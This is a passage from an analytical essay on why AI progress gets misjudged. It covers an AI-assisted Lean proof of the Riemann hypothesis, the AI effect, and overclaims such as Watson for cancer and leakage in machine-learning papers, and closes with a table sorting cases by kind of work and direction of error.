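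Other forecasters also expected to wait longer. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median answer to *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, though only 17 people took part and the question required AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. The possibility had hardly escaped attention, however. A group of 230 forecasters gave a 38% chance in answer to a question by isinlor (2020), *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*

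On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes up to a given value can stray from a known approximation. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

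The proof is extremely hard for people to read. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more Lean than people have ever written. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers but gave up on it as an "unreadable travesty of slop" after more than 250,000 pages.

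Recognition still came almost immediately. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several proof-checking programs accepted the code. Experts also had to check that the theorem in the code really was the Riemann hypothesis, as Yates (2026) noted in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. A person can do that without following the proof, because the hypothesis is short. By November 23, Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) was explaining the result to the general public, and TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) had put the proof's unreadability in its headline. AlphaFold's victory in protein prediction was similar, in that its output was unreadable but specialists already cared about the question and trusted the test.

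The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand conjectures, many of which hardly anyone had tried to prove. Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* quotes an estimate that AI had helped move about 100 of them to the solved list in a few months, mostly by finding solutions that already existed in the literature. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, says people wouldn't search all the problems for the easiest ones, which is roughly what AI does.

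AI's skill at the tedious work of searching mathematical literature attracted attention partly through an overclaim. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that the model had only found published solutions that he didn't know about. Searching decades of papers for a forgotten proof is valuable, but the announcement made it sound as if GPT-5 had solved open problems.

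### Progress that most people couldn't see

By late 2024, many news reports suggested that AI progress was slowing. In *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) argued that it had continued where most people wouldn't see it. In June 2023, the best model did barely better than guessing on the hardest set of PhD-level science questions. By September 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored higher than the experts. The best score for repairing real software had risen from 4.4% to about 72% within a year. People who didn't do graduate-level science or programming would see little of this progress, but they would still see chatbots miscount the letters in "strawberry".

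This kind of invisibility differs from illegible output, because a chemist can read and judge a model's answer to a chemistry question even though most people can't. Lovely's evidence about public awareness was thin, however. He pointed to headlines and to news sites that hadn't mentioned OpenAI's o3 model, but didn't measure what people believed. Most of his evidence of progress came from benchmarks, which don't show how useful a model is outside a test.

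Lovely's *TIME* article, which argued that AI was making progress outsiders couldn't see, also relied on a false source. It originally cited a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, on how an AI tool affected scientists at an unnamed company. The paper described private data, so readers had no practical way to check it. MIT later disowned the paper, and *TIME* removed the reference in November 2025. *Is AI hitting a wall or moving faster than ever*, a forum post that draws on Lovely's article, still includes the claim that AI tools reduced job satisfaction for 82% of scientists, a figure that matches one in the disowned paper.

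Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar argument in *Import AI 438* in December 2025 but gave a different explanation. He described getting Claude to build a simulation of predators and prey in about five minutes, when a similar project had once taken him several weeks. He thought most people missed such abilities because they lacked the time or curiosity to try anything difficult. This is weak evidence, since it is one anecdote from someone whose company sells the model. But his explanation doesn't depend on the work being tedious, fast or unreadable, and the simulation he described was fun to watch.

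### The AI effect

People can also notice an ability and then stop giving machines credit for it, a habit now called the AI effect. Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler remarked that "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He writes in his *CV* that people usually misquote this as a remark about artificial intelligence. Noahpinion suggests that a century ago most people would have counted fast calculation and a good memory as part of intelligence, and that people stopped doing so once computers had both.

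People sometimes have good reason to stop treating a task as a test of intelligence once a machine can do it. Many people thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, and Deep Blue showed that it didn't. This change of view, known as the AI effect, causes people to miss superhuman performance only if they go on to underrate what the machine can do.

Santoro and Monin (2023) tested a related idea in five studies with 5,111 participants. They listed 20 human attributes, ten that people largely share with AI, such as using logic and remembering things, and ten that seem distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour. Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, describes the main experiment, in which about 800 people read an article about either advances in AI or trees, then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who read about AI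 rated the distinctively human attributes higher but, to the researchers' surprise, didn't rate the shared ones lower.

The result supports only part of the popular account. Participants rated what makes someone human, not whether a task requires intelligence or how well a machine performs it. The ratings for logic didn't fall, though they should have if people downgraded every skill that machines acquire. The experiment also measured a reaction to one article, while the AI effect is supposed to develop over years as a technology becomes familiar.

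People may make the same shift when judging art. The preprint *Moving the Goal Posts* found that participants who had first judged an AI-made sculpture then judged a human-made one more heavily on criteria that apply less well to AI. This finding also concerns what people value, not how capable they think AI is.

A November 2023 poll of 1,527 Americans comes closer to Tesler's remark. In *Why We Keep Moving the Goalposts on Artificial Intelligence*, Gustafson, Goldberg and Gustafson (2024) report that 61% considered chatbots to be AI, compared with 38% for translation tools and 31% for navigation apps. They present this as an example of the AI effect, but a single poll can't show that anyone changed their mind, and many people may never have thought of navigation apps as AI. The poll does suggest that a superb route-planning program would do little for the public's opinion of AI, since most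 people wouldn't count it as AI.

Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes a newer example, in which GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025 and barely made the news. People couldn't reliably tell the model from a human in conversation. Conversation is neither tedious nor unreadable, so dullness can't explain the lack of coverage.

### Claims that didn't hold up

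In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic had about 55% more radiologists than in 2016, the *New York Times* reported. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. In 2017 CheXNet came close to radiologists at one image-analysis task, so he was less wrong about AI's ability to read images than about the need for radiologists.

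After Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, IBM promoted it as a tool for treating cancer. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson project before shelving it. A hospital in India found that Watson's recommendations agreed with its own specialists' in 93% of breast cancer cases, but this doesn't show that any patient did better. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described some of Watson's recommendations as unsafe and incorrect. IBM sold much of its health business in 2022.

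Researchers still disagree about how well Google's AI arranges the parts of a computer chip. Engineers have to place large blocks of circuitry so that the wires between them are short and signals arrive on time, and it is hard to judge a layout by looking at it. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported in *A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design* (2021) that the AI could produce layouts as good as experts' or better in under six hours. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the method in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) and found that older techniques and commercial software often did better. Google's researchers replied that the rebuilt version had skipped an important training stage and used far less computing power.

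Google has used the method in several generations of its own chips, which is good evidence that it works. Outsiders still can't tell whether it beats the alternatives, because they can't see how other methods would have done on the same secret designs.

Scientific papers can unintentionally overstate AI's performance. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2023) studied leakage, which occurs when a model is trained or tested with information it shouldn't have. For example, if some of each patient's scans are used for training and others for testing, a network can score well by recognising patients from the training data. Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They also re-examined studies in which complex models seemed far better than older statistical methods at predicting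 civil wars, and the advantage disappeared once they corrected the errors.

They were collecting known errors, so their count doesn't show what share of all papers have the problem. Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim (2024) did estimate a share for one field in *Weak Baselines and Reporting Biases Lead to Overoptimism*. They looked at 76 papers claiming that machine learning had beaten standard methods for solving equations about fluids, and found that 60 (79%) had compared it with a weak baseline.

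Suppose a neural network simulates airflow over a wing in one second with an error of 1%, while a standard program takes 100 seconds with an error of 0.01%. The network looks 100 times faster. But if the standard program could reach an error of 1% in half a second by using a coarser grid, the network takes twice as long for the same accuracy.

The human results that AI is compared with can also be out of date. In 2026 the institute behind the Olympiad forecasts announced that several AI models had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human results all came from 2024, while the models had kept improving and the people had no chance to compete again. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound.

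False claims about AI performance are harder to expose when the work is illegible. Suppose developers claim that 100 systems beat the best experts, but only 20 do. If outsiders can read the work and catch 90% of the false claims, 8 false claims are left, so 71% of the remaining claims are true. If the work is unreadable and outsiders catch only 10%, 72 false claims are left, and just 22% of the remaining claims are true. It is then reasonable to doubt any particular claim, including the 20 true ones. Illegibility can therefore lead people who trust the claims to overrate AI, and people who have learned to distrust them to underrate it.

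### Which way the errors go

Sorting the cases by the kind of work involved doesn't produce the pattern that the claim about tedious and unreadable domains predicts.

| Case | Kind of work | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas against clinicians | Dull, easy to follow | Underrated |
| Go before 2016 | Glamorous, easy to follow | Underestimated |
| Competition mathematics, 2021–25 | Glamorous, easy to mark | Underestimated |
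| Hacking challenges, 2025 | Exciting, easy to mark | Underestimated |
| Millennium Prize Problems | Glamorous, largely unreadable | Underestimated |
| Altered images, 2021–22 | Technical, easy to mark | Overestimated |
| Radiologists, 2016 | Repetitive, high stakes | Overestimated |
| Watson for cancer | High stakes, slow to check | Overrated |
| Fluid simulation | Technical, hard for outsiders to check | Often overrated |
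| Predicting civil wars | Public interest, errors hidden in the data | Overrated |
| Chip placement | Unreadable layouts, private data | Disputed |

AI progress in glamorous fields surprised people at least as often as progress in dull ones. Only one of the five underestimates involves tedious work, and only one involves output that people can't read. Several of the overestimates come from work that outsiders found hard or slow to check. But these are well-known cases, not a random sample, and adding or dropping a few could change the balance.

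Most of the underestimates also aren't cases of people overlooking an ability that already existed. Coulom was wrong about when a machine would master Go, but in 2014 there was no superhuman Go program to overlook. The clinicians' neglect of formulas is the clearest historical case of people underrating an ability that somebody had already measured.

Forecasting contests favour prestigious tests for much the same reasons as researchers. Nobody in the 2022 tournament had to predict when software would order toilet brushes better than a professional buyer, so a surprise there would not have contradicted any forecast. Organisers could fix this by drawing duties at random from a list of jobs such as O\*NET, asking for forecasts of how AI will compare with skilled workers at each duty, and paying for a fair trial on the forecast date.
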